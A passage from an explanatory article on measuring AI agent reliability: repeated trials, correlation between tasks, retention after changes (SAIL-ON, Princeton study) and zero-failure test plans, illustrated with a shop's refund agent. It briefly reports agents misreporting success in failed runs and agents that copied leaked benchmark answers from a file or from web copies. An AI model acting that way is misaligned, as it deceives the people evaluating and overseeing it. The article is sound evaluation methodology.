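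The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The top models' average family score of 85.8% is much higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 16 right in 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The top models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in relatively few families. If the wrong 3% of answers all came from families that the model always failed completely, the family score would be 97%. If they all came from single prompts that the model always failed, with no two in the same family, 12% of families would contain such a prompt and the score would be 88%. The observed average is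 close to the second figure, although other mixtures of errors could also produce it.

Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. Each family has four prompts, so if Astra had never missed more than one prompt in a family, it would have lost at least 8.8% of the family score. It lost only 7.6%, so in some families it must have made mistakes on at least two prompts. This suggests that it had trouble with the skill itself and not just with one awkward picture or phrase.

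Errors in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in another 23%. A large share is to be expected because 58% of the prompts include an image, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text. A model may be able to recheck a calculation by thinking longer, but if it has misread the picture, it will keep reasoning from the wrong facts.

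People averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seeds, which is lower than the top five models scored on the whole exam. That average probably overstates how well people do, because a seed was kept only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. The exam is therefore good evidence that leading models are inconsistent on easy questions, but not that they are less consistent than people would be if asked each question several times.

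### Choosing questions because a model failed them

Keeping only seeds that at least one model failed can raise the average failure rate considerably. The five models made a total of 20 attempts at each candidate seed. Suppose every model has a 1% chance of failing one candidate on each attempt and a 10% chance of failing another. The first candidate has an 18% chance of being kept, and the second has an 88% chance. If half the candidates were of each kind, the average failure rate would be 5.5% before filtering and about 8.5% after.

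The filter also favors newer models. It could admit questions that GPT-5.5 kept failing, but not questions that only a later model would fail. A new model that makes just as many mistakes as the old ones, but on different questions, would therefore score higher on this exam. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that leading models have made significant progress on the exam over the last six months. Much of that progress may be real, but some may come from the filter, because the questions were selected based on the failures of last spring's models.

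Some seeds must also have passed the filter because of a single unlucky answer, and those would look easier when retested, even with the same model. An evaluator can roughly estimate this effect by comparing seeds with their variants, provided the variants didn't have to pass the filter. If models do worse on the seeds than on variants of the same difficulty, this selection effect is probably the reason.

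Filtering is still useful, because an exam on which every model scored 100% would not help anyone choose between them. The shop owner could also build a list from the refund requests that the old agent got wrong and run it after every repair. But a pass rate of 85% on that list would not show whether the agent gets 95% of ordinary requests right.

### How much evidence the repeats provide

If the owner runs 20 requests five times each, there are 100 results, but they are worth less than 100 results from different requests. With the second 80% agent, the four extra runs of each request add nothing, because they always repeat the first result. With the first, every run is as informative as a new request. Real agents are somewhere in between, and the usual measure of where is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

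ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between the tasks' success rates and σ_w² is the average variance between trials of the same task. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation for agents on two benchmarks, usually with 64 trials per question. On GAIA, whose questions take several steps and often need tools, the values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents, they ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. The lowest value, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it got 6.6% right. About 70% of the variation in its results on those questions was chance from one trial to the next.

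They also compare two agents that are both right 73% of the time, one with a correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. Pass^2 equals the square of the average success rate plus the correlation times the variance of a single result, so the first agent would succeed twice in a row on 66% of tasks and the second on 59%.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. That seems too strict. Suppose an agent always fails the same 20% of requests and succeeds at the rest, then improves until it gets every kind of request right 98% of the time. Its correlation falls from 1 to 0, even though the shop now sees 2% of requests fail instead of 20%. The correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, and it will be low whenever all the tasks are about equally hard.

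It is more useful for working out an effective sample size, the number of results from different tasks that would be as informative about the average. For n tasks with T trials each,

effective sample size = nT / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC).

With 20 requests, five trials each and a correlation of 0.6, the owner's 100 results provide as much information as 100/3.4, or about 29, independent results. If the agent's observed pass rate is 95%, treating all 100 results as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.2 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 4.0. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in one formula for the standard error but avoid it in a later formula in the same paper.

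Estimating the correlation takes a fair number of trials. With only two trials per question, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.43, compared with 0.30 after 64, because with few trials some of the chance variation looks like a difference between tasks. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

Variants create the same problem. Four versions of one question are more alike than four unrelated questions, as Astra's mistakes suggest, so the 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam don't amount to 544 separate pieces of evidence. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues allow for this by computing their confidence intervals from whole families of variants. They draw 136 families at random from the exam, allowing the same one to come up more than once, work out the score and repeat this 10,000 times. The spread of the scores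 shows how much the result depends on which families were in the exam. If Astra passed or failed each family as a whole, its score of 92.4% would have a margin of roughly 4.5 points either way.

The owner should do the same with reworded requests, treating all versions of one request as a single unit. What the versions have in common also matters. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compare an agent's outputs on a prompt and its variants in pairs and average their similarity. They found that agents that handled reworded instructions well could still fail when the task's surroundings changed, for example when the description of a software fault was in a separate issue tracker. A set containing only rewordings would have missed this.

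Their statistical test is less useful than the average. It checks whether an agent is perfectly consistent, which a single mismatch already disproves. It also assumes that all tasks in a benchmark have the same expected consistency, which is hard to reconcile with mistakes as concentrated as those in Humanity's First Exam.

### More requests or more repeats

Every run costs money, so the owner has to choose between testing more requests and repeating each one more often. For n tasks with T trials each, the variance of the average pass rate is

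σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT).

With a fixed budget of nT runs, the second term stays the same however the owner divides them between tasks and trials. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the owner gets the most precise average by running as many different tasks as possible, even if each runs only once. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of 400 runs where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Using 100 tasks with four trials each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 tasks with 40 trials each. A ratio of five is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% when the two variances are equal.

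Bjarnason and colleagues, on the other hand, recommend several runs per task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make clear that the two recommendations suit different purposes. If a researcher is comparing two agents on the same 500 software repairs and wants each agent's true average on that fixed set, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and enough repeats will make the estimate as precise as needed. If the aim is to predict how an agent will do on tasks outside the set, it remains uncertain how typical those 500 are, however many times each is run. Extra runs also can't make up for a set that leaves out an important kind of task.

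The shop owner mainly wants to predict how the agent will handle future requests, so different requests are more useful than repeats. With 200 runs, a pass rate of 95% and a correlation of 0.6, using 200 different requests gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, while running 40 requests five times each gives about 2.8. But with one run per request, the owner can't compute pass^4 or tell an occasional failure from a permanent one. A reasonable compromise would be to run 150 requests once and another 10 five times each. The 10 could be those where a mistake costs most, such as expensive orders close to the 14-day limit. The owner should report their results separately because they aren't a random sample.

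### Long tasks

Tasks with many steps give two runs more chances to diverge. If every mistake were final and independent of the others, an agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks. Rojas makes a similar point about the scores on Humanity's First Exam. But this calculation for steps uses the same shortcut as the earlier one for trials, and it has the same weakness. Mistakes may be concentrated in a few difficult steps, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

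In 2026, ten models made 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in four length groups. The effect of length depended heavily on the type of work. On software tasks, a score for how well performance held up fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some models also moved several ranks when they were compared on reliability on long tasks instead of success in a single attempt. An evaluator therefore can't predict an agent's performance on long tasks from its pass rate on short ones, even with a formula that adjusts for the number of steps.

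The more capable models in that comparison varied more from run to run as tasks got longer. This is not necessarily a fault, since a weak model that fails every long task is perfectly consistent. The leading models also broke down completely most often, in up to 19% of runs, because they tried ambitious plans that they sometimes lost control of. Giving the agents a memory for their own notes made all ten models worse on the long tasks.

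Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators will be tempted to repeat them less often, even though a single run is least informative on long tasks. Most refund requests take only a few steps, but a dispute over several items may take dozens of messages and database lookups. If disputes make up 2% of the requests in a test of 200, the agent can fail all four and still score 98%.

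## Measuring how much capability is kept as conditions change

Suppose the refund agent gets 90% of requests right with the new database and the 14-day policy. To find out how much it has lost, the owner needs a score measured the same way under the original conditions. The shop's old figure of 98% isn't a reliable baseline, because it comes from last year's requests and perhaps an earlier version of the model. The owner should keep a copy of the old database, run the agent on it to get a baseline, then make the change and run the agent again. The model version, number of trials and scoring should stay the same, and so should the requests as far as possible. If the correct answer to a request depends on the policy, the answer key needs a separate answer for each policy.

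If the owner changes the database and the policy together, a lower score doesn't show which of them caused the loss. Two more runs, one with only the new database and one with only the new policy, would help separate their effects. The baseline is also worth running twice, because identical runs can differ by several points, so a loss of that size may be chance.

### Difference, ratio and failures

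Let A₀ be the baseline pass rate and A₁ the pass rate after the change. The table applies three simple measures to the refund agent, assuming its new baseline is again 98%, and to a much weaker agent that also loses eight points.

| Measure | Formula | From 98% to 90% | From 20% to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | A₀ − A₁ | 8 points | 8 points |
| Ratio | A₁ / A₀ | 92% | 60% |
| Growth in failures | (1 − A₁) / (1 − A₀) | 5 times | 1.1 times |

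A retention of 92% can hide a large increase in failures. If the shop handles a thousand requests a week, the agent's mistakes rise from 20 to 100, and the staff who deal with complaints have five times as much work. For the weak agent, the growth in failures is misleading because failures rise by only a tenth while the agent loses two in every five of its successes. An evaluator who reports both pass rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

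None of the three measures accounts for the score an agent could get without any skill. If 80% of refund requests deserve payment, an agent that always pays scores 80%. The owner can correct for this by computing (A − c) / (1 − c), where A is the agent's score and c is the unskilled agent's score. The result is the share of the possible improvement over c that the agent achieves. The refund agent's share falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so it has kept only 56% of its skill. The value of c can also change with the conditions. If only 70% of requests deserve payment under the 14-day policy, the agent's share after the change is 0.67 and its retention is 74%.

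Some researchers cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better after the change scores the same as one that does just as well as before. This keeps the measure between 0 and 1, but it hides real improvements and biases the average downward. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 80% both before and after the change, and the evaluator measures each rate with 100 independent trials. By chance, the second score will be higher than the first about as often as it is lower. The cap reduces ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves lower ratios unchanged, so the average capped ratio is about 0.97 even though the change had no effect.

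### Hidden changes in the SAIL-ON programme

A developer who knows which change is coming can tune the agent for it, and the test then measures preparation more than retention. The US military research agency DARPA ran a programme, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), in which the developers didn't know which change was coming. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes how one group of teams created changes, which the programme calls novelties, and another group built agents that had to detect, characterise and cope with them. The programme focused on changes that break an agent's assumptions about its environment.

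The teams arranged novelties into eight levels. The programme started with objects and saved rules, goals and events for its third phase. The table gives examples of the levels for the refund agent.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no will of their own | The shop starts selling downloads |
| 2. Agents | Participants that do have one | Customers' own AI assistants write in |
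| 3. Actions | The behaviour of other participants | Customers send photographs of damaged goods |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | One order can belong to two customers |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things at once | Customers swap items before returning them |
| 6. Rules | Constraints that apply to everything | The return period falls to 14 days |
| 7. Goals | The aims of other participants | Some customers try to get refunds for goods they keep |
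| 8. Events | Changes that no participant causes | A flood closes the returns warehouse |

A higher level isn't always harder for the agent, so the teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, based on how difficult they should be to detect and accommodate.

One of the test domains was the board game Monopoly. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) entered an agent and report its results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. The agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position from the current rents, properties and dice probabilities, which it updates when it notices a change. An independent team ran the agent in series of 100 games against three opponents with a fixed, simple strategy. In one game of each series, the team introduced a novelty that stayed for the remaining games. Gopalakrishnan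 and colleagues didn't know the possible novelties beforehand, and afterwards they learned only the type and grade of those in the test.

Before any novelty was introduced, the agent won 76.5% of its games, and the best rival entry won 63.6%. The table shows the agent's results afterwards. Class novelties are new kinds of thing or action, attribute novelties are changes to values such as rents, and representation novelties include changes to the position of properties on the board. The retention column shows the win rate after the novelty divided by 76.5%.

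| Novelty | Grade | Win rate after | Retention | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Easy | 71.1% | 93% | 40% |
| Class | Medium | 64.9% | 85% | 47% |
| Class | Hard | 28.9% | 38% | 48% |
| Attribute | Easy | 70.5% | 92% | 90% |
| Attribute | Medium | 94.4% | 123% | 90% |
| Attribute | Hard | 61.5% | 80% | 75% |
| Representation | Easy | 75.0% | 98% | 52% |
| Representation | Medium | 78.1% | 102% | 32% |
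| Representation | Hard | 81.6% | 107% | 32% |

The agent kept most of its win rate in eight of the nine groups. It lost most of it in the ninth, hard class novelties, where the best rival had a win rate of 43.2%. In three groups the agent won more often than before. Nobody outside the evaluation team can say why, because the details are hidden, but its opponents couldn't adapt their strategy, and some of the novelties may have hurt them more than the agent. A win rate depends on the opponents as well as the agent, so it can rise without the agent improving.

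SAIL-ON's own measure, novelty reaction performance, divides the agent's win rate after the novelty by a baseline agent's win rate before it. Because the denominator is the same for every team, the measure ranks teams by how well they do after the change, and a low starting win rate doesn't improve a team's score. Unlike retention, though, it can be high even when an agent has lost much of its original win rate. If the baseline agent wins 25% of its games, as it would against three copies of itself, the agent's novelty reaction performance under hard class novelties would be 28.9/25, or 1.16. That looks like a success, although the agent has lost more than 60% of its original win rate.

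### The drop, the recovery and noticing the change

An average over all the games after a change mixes the agent's first reaction with whatever it learns later. Suppose two agents each won 76% of their games before the change, and 50 games remain in the series. One wins 40% of the first ten and 76% of the rest, while the other wins 68.8% throughout. Both average 68.8% over the 50 games, although only the first returns to its earlier win rate.

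*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal behind a locked door. The agent learns that the yellow key opens the door, but then, without warning, only the blue key works. Performance drops sharply, and an agent that can adapt gets back to its old level sooner. An evaluator can therefore measure the immediate drop, how much of it the agent recovers and how long that takes. If the refund agent falls from 98% to 80% on the day of the move and settles at 94% a week later, the immediate drop is 18 points, and the agent has recovered 14 of them in a week.

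Balloch and colleagues study agents that keep training after the change. A language model usually doesn't train while it is in use, so a refund agent recovers only if it keeps notes or someone edits its instructions. The owner can measure the immediate drop in performance by clearing the notes before each trial. Measuring recovery requires keeping the notes and running the requests in order. The trials then depend on one another, so each full sequence counts as one observation, and the owner needs to run several.

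Detecting a change and coping with it are separate abilities. In the Monopoly test, the agent detected only 32% of hard representation novelties but won 81.6% of its games after them. It read some values directly from the game state, so it could probably use the new ones without recognising that they were new. It detected more of the hard class novelties than of the easy ones, but lost most of its games after the hard ones.

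An agent that suspects a change can pass the request to a person, which helps the shop even when the agent can't handle the change itself. The calendar agents with out-of-date experience instead reported success in nearly every failed run.

SAIL-ON counts a detection only if the agent raised no false alarm earlier in the series. If an agent wrongly reports a change in 1% of games, it has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 games, so its detection score for changes after the fiftieth game can't be much above 61%. The score therefore depends partly on when the change comes, so an evaluator should report false alarms separately from missed changes.

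### When the task itself has become harder

An agent's score can fall after a change even if the agent has lost no ability. Suppose the new database stores orders and payments separately, so that a refund takes two lookups instead of one. An agent that gets each lookup right 98% of the time, with independent errors, now gets about 96% of requests right instead of 98%. It fails about twice as often, even though it is as good at lookups as before.

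Balloch and colleagues sort novelties by how they change the length of the best solution. A barrier makes it longer (a door that needed one key now needs two), a shortcut makes it shorter (the door is no longer locked), and a delta leaves the length unchanged (a different key opens the door). A drop in performance after a delta is better evidence of lost capability than the same drop after a barrier, because a barrier also makes the task longer. A shortcut can hide a failure to adapt, because an agent that still fetches the key will succeed anyway, so the evaluator has to count steps as well as successes.

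The length of the best solution is easy to work out in a grid world, but often not elsewhere. Doctor and colleagues distinguish the complexity of a domain, meaning the range of situations that can arise in it, from the difficulty that a particular novelty causes within it. Part of the complexity comes from the environment and the task and would be the same for any agent, while the rest depends on the agent's goals, skills and way of planning. They review several partial measures, such as the number of possible states, the number of actions that lead from one state to another, and the length of the shortest description of an agent that could reach a given score. They propose a framework for combining such components but do not provide a finished scale.

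One example is an underwater robot whose developers built its control system in a simulator, where each sensor reading corresponded to one state of the world. In the sea, noise produces many different readings for the same state, so the robot would have kept reporting discrepancies and making new plans until it froze or drifted off course. The developers grouped similar readings together, and the existing planning software then worked. Before that change, the robot would have scored close to zero, although its ability to plan was intact.

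Difficulty grades assigned in advance can't replace measuring difficulty. In the Monopoly test, the grades predicted the agent's win rate poorly. The agent won more games as representation novelties went from easy to hard, and it did better on medium attribute novelties than on easy ones. However, the grades were meant to cover detection as well as play, and different agents may find different changes hard.

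A more direct method is to build a second agent specially for the new conditions, using the same model, and to give it the same test. If R₁ is its score, the loss splits into two parts:

A₀ − A₁ = (A₀ − R₁) + (R₁ − A₁).

The first part estimates how much harder the task has become, and the second how much worse the old agent does because it was prepared for the old conditions. If the new agent gets 95% of requests right, three of the refund agent's eight lost points come from the harder task and five from its old preparation. Rewriting the instructions and clearing the notes might recover those five. Recovering the other three would require a better model or a simpler process. The split assumes that the two agents would do equally well under the original conditions, which the owner should check, and that someone has prepared the new agent properly.

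### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University carried out the largest measurement of this kind for current agents. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after faulty ones were removed. Each agent did every task five times under unchanged conditions. The researchers then introduced three kinds of change, one at a time, and used the capped ratio to score how much of its accuracy each agent kept.

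For the first kind, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user. One version of a question about Paris reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The second kind changed the format of tools and data. In τ-bench, for example, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. The third kind made tools fail, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits.

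In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results over both benchmarks, agents kept 76% to 96% of their original accuracy after rewording, 82% to 100% after format changes and 81% to 100% when tools failed. Their outcome consistency, which is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. A preprint had reported lower values because its formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula.

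Three of the models show why these scores mean little without the accuracy beside them. The GAIA rows in the table come from Princeton University's *Benchmark*, and the τ-bench rows come from the university's pages on individual models (*Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*).

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Kept after rewording | Kept after format changes | Kept with failing tools |
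|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 66% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 73% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest accuracy of the 15 agents but ties for the highest consistency, because it fails most tasks every time. On τ-bench, it keeps more of its accuracy than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 still solves almost three times as many tasks after the format changes. An accuracy of 20.5% is only about five of the 26 tasks, so failing one more would lower Haiku's retention by about a fifth.

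Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a τ-bench agent has few valid actions to choose from, which limits the effect of a slight misreading. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may start a different web search and build every later step on it. The refund agent's work is more like τ-bench in this respect, though a long dispute may leave more room for misunderstanding.

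#### Mild changes and leaked answers

Most agents scored close to 100% with failing tools, partly because the failures were mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. According to the published code outline, the software that injected the fault then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before returning an error. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls ended in an error that reached the agent. An agent that made ten calls would have met an error in about one task in five. GPT-5.2's result on GAIA is therefore surprisingly bad, while the other agents' near-perfect scores don't show that they could cope with a tool that was down for an hour.

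The format changes were also mild. They preserved all meaning, and in τ-bench the test software translated the agent's calls back into the old format. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test restructured databases or new versions of a tool's interface. Their results are encouraging for a shop that only renames its fields, but they don't cover the switch to a 14-day limit or an agent that still has notes from the old database.

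Leaked answers can also make retention look too high. While auditing the GAIA set-up, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went directly to copies of the benchmark on the web. An agent that looks up an answer will get it right however the question is worded, which inflates both scores and moves the ratio towards 1. The final results come from a version that removes the answers from the file and blocks the common web copies.

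Other limits affect the accuracy figures. Each benchmark used a single scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools), and a different scaffold might have changed the results. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which they think may overstate reliability for agents that work best at a higher setting. The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, so the results don't cover any models released since.

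#### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Claude 3 Haiku averages 16.7% accuracy over the two benchmarks and scores 0.69 for reliability. The most accurate agent averages 80.0% and scores 0.85.

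That comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 on reliability, so that score has much less room to rise than accuracy. About four fifths of the difference in reliability between these two agents comes from predictability, and their scores for consistency and robustness are only 0.05 apart. Comparing similar models gives more convincing evidence on consistency. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60.

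Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own test because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept the objection that a capable enough model would also be reliable, but only for a model that is always right. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, they reply, and researchers will keep writing harder ones. In their plain-language account, they also consider whether reliability is already rising fast enough. Extending the trend in a straight line would take agents to 100% in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

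Measuring consistency separately from accuracy is less informative as accuracy rises. An agent with an average accuracy of 80% can have an outcome consistency anywhere between 0.36 and 1, but at 99% the lowest possible value is 0.96. Measuring retention is informative even when accuracy is 100%, because a perfect score under the original conditions sets no lower limit on the score under new ones. In ToolRobustBench, the three models that made no mistakes on the undisturbed tasks got barely half of them right under heavy disturbance.

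## Setting the pass threshold and the number of trials

The refund agent's threshold of 95% has been a round number so far, but the shop owner can work one out from costs. Let f be the share of requests the agent gets wrong, g the share a clerk gets wrong, L the average cost of a wrong decision, and s the amount the shop saves on each request by using the agent. The agent is worth using if it saves more than its extra mistakes cost, so if s > (f − g)L, or

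f < g + s/L.

Suppose clerks get 1% of requests wrong, a wrong decision costs $50, and the agent saves $2 per request. Then the agent can fail on up to 1% + 2/50 = 5% of requests, so the pass threshold is 95%. For expensive orders, where a wrong decision might cost $200, the limit is 2% and the threshold is 98%.

Human review lowers the threshold if the reviewers catch most of the mistakes. Suppose a clerk checks every decision before any money moves. The review costs $1 of the $2 saving, and the clerk catches 80% of the agent's errors. A fifth of the failures then reach customers, so the condition becomes 0.2f < 1% + 1/50, and the agent can fail on up to 15% of requests. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the limit is 6%. The owner therefore has to measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch, since people who check a system that is nearly always right may stop looking closely.

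Some failures do far more harm than others, and a single threshold doesn't distinguish between them. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, discuss software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. Clearing a child to buy alcohol creates a legal problem for the shop, whereas stopping an adult only means that an assistant has to check. The researchers therefore set the cut-off age just high enough that the software clears none of the under-18s in the test, and measure how many adults it still clears. In a simulation with 60 under-18s, the cut-off was 23.4 years and the software cleared 82% of adults. With 600, one badly misjudged child pushed the cut-off to 26.9 years, and the software cleared only 71% of adults. The researchers warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable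 than it is. The shop owner could treat wrong payments the same way, by letting the agent hand doubtful requests to a clerk, allowing no wrong payments in the test, and counting how many requests the agent still handles alone.

The definition of failure also has to cover every requirement that matters. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested control programs for simulated robots and counted a run as a failure if the robot either missed its goal or broke a safety limit. One program completed its task in 98.5% of runs but broke the safety limit in 99.8% of them.

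### Tests that allow no failures

An agent with a true pass rate below the threshold can still score above it by chance. For example, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% has a 39% chance of getting at least 19 of 20 requests right. The owner therefore needs a result that an agent below the threshold would rarely achieve.

The simplest test of this kind allows no failures. If the true pass rate is θ and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials succeed is θⁿ. A worse agent has an even smaller chance. To keep the chance of a false pass at or below α, the owner needs θⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms, and remembering that the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, gives

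n ≥ ln α / ln θ.

For a threshold of 95% and a false-pass risk of 10%, the agent has to get 45 out of 45 trials right (2.303/0.0513 = 44.9, rounded up). Engineers say this result supports 95% reliability at 90% confidence. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the agent has to get 299 out of 299 right.

GS and colleagues explain that the reliability threshold reflects how much risk the user will accept, while the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials. At 90% confidence, an agent at or below the threshold would pass at most 10% of the time. This doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 90% chance of being good enough, because if nearly all the agents a shop tests are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

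If a system has no failures during testing, the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that it meets the threshold is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate. A threshold of 99.9% takes about 3,000 trials, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggested a range between these two thresholds for high-stakes unattended work.

### The price in false fails

A zero-failure test is short, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with a true pass rate of 97% is better than the owner requires, yet it has only about a 25% chance (0.97⁴⁵) of passing 45 trials in a row. Even an agent with a 99% pass rate fails the test more than a third of the time.

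A longer test can allow some failures and still keep the false-pass risk at 10%. If it allows up to c failures, the chance that an agent with failure rate f passes is

C(n, 0)(1−f)ⁿ + C(n, 1)f(1−f)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, c)fᶜ(1−f)ⁿ⁻ᶜ,

and the evaluator looks for the smallest n that brings this down to 10% when f is 5%. GS and colleagues list the results: 77 trials for one failure, 105 for two, 306 for ten and 2,275 for a hundred. The observed pass rate has to be 98.7% in the 77-trial test, but only 95.6% in the longest.

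The table gives each plan's chance of passing agents with different true pass rates.

| Plan | 90% agent | 95% agent | 97% agent | 98% agent | 99% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 45 | 0.9% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| Up to 1 in 77 | 0.3% | 10% | 32% | 54% | 82% |
| Up to 2 in 105 | 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 65% | 91% |
| Up to 10 in 306 | under 0.1% | 10% | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Plotting a row of this table, with the true pass rate on the horizontal axis and the chance of passing on the vertical axis, gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. Running more trials makes the curve steeper, and so closer to the vertical step that a perfect test would have at the threshold. Allowing more failures without adding trials moves the curve to the left, so both good and bad agents pass more often.

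An evaluator can choose a plan by setting two requirements for the curve. The owner might want an agent with a 95% success rate to pass the test at most 10% of the time, and one with a 98% success rate to pass at least 90% of the time. A test of 258 trials that allows up to eight failures meets both requirements, with pass probabilities of 9.9% and 92%.

The owner can use the costs to choose which reliability levels to specify. At 4,000 requests a month, a 90% agent would lose the shop about $10,000 a month compared with clerks, and a 98% agent would save about $6,000. An agent at 94.9% would lose only about $200, so passing one would matter little. The 45-trial test almost always rejects the 90% agent, but it also rejects the 98% agent 60% of the time, and the shop then misses out on the savings. If the owner allowed one failure in the same 45 trials, the 98% agent would pass 77% of the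 time and the 90% agent 5%. The owner could then claim 95% reliability with only about 66% confidence. That may be the better choice for this shop, but it would be a bad one where a failure could injure somebody.

The owner has to choose the plan before the test. Suppose the agent fails once in the first 45 trials and the owner then switches to the 77-trial plan by running 32 more. Each plan alone has a false-pass risk of 10%, but letting the agent pass under either one raises the risk to about 14.5%. Letting the agent retake the whole test after failing it also raises the risk.

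### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A fixed plan treats every agent that doesn't pass as a failure, even if the evidence against it is weak. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after a change, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive." The evaluator calculates a 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. The test is inconclusive if the threshold lies inside the interval.

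Suppose an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the threshold is 85%. The observed rate is 90%, but the result is inconclusive because the interval, 78.6% to 95.7%, includes the threshold. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the result is still inconclusive because the lower end of the interval is 82.6%. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the lower end is 85.1% and the agent passes. If only 50 trials are run, the agent needs at least 48 successes to pass, fails with 37 or fewer, and gets an inconclusive result with 38 to 47.

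This rule is stricter than the zero-failure plan for 90% confidence. A 95% interval leaves about 2.5% at each end, so an agent needs 73 trials without a failure to pass a 95% threshold. After 45 such trials, the verdict would be inconclusive under this rule, although the agent would pass under the zero-failure plan. Anyone reporting a pass therefore has to give the confidence level as well as the threshold.

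The third verdict, inconclusive, is useful because it separates an agent that is probably bad from one the owner hasn't tested enough. But the owner may be tempted to keep adding trials and recalculating the interval until the agent passes. The interval accounts for chance only when it is calculated once, and each recalculation gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. The owner also has to decide what happens if the money runs out before the result is clear. For a new agent, it makes sense either not to deploy it after an inconclusive result or to deploy it only with a clerk checking each decision.

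### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

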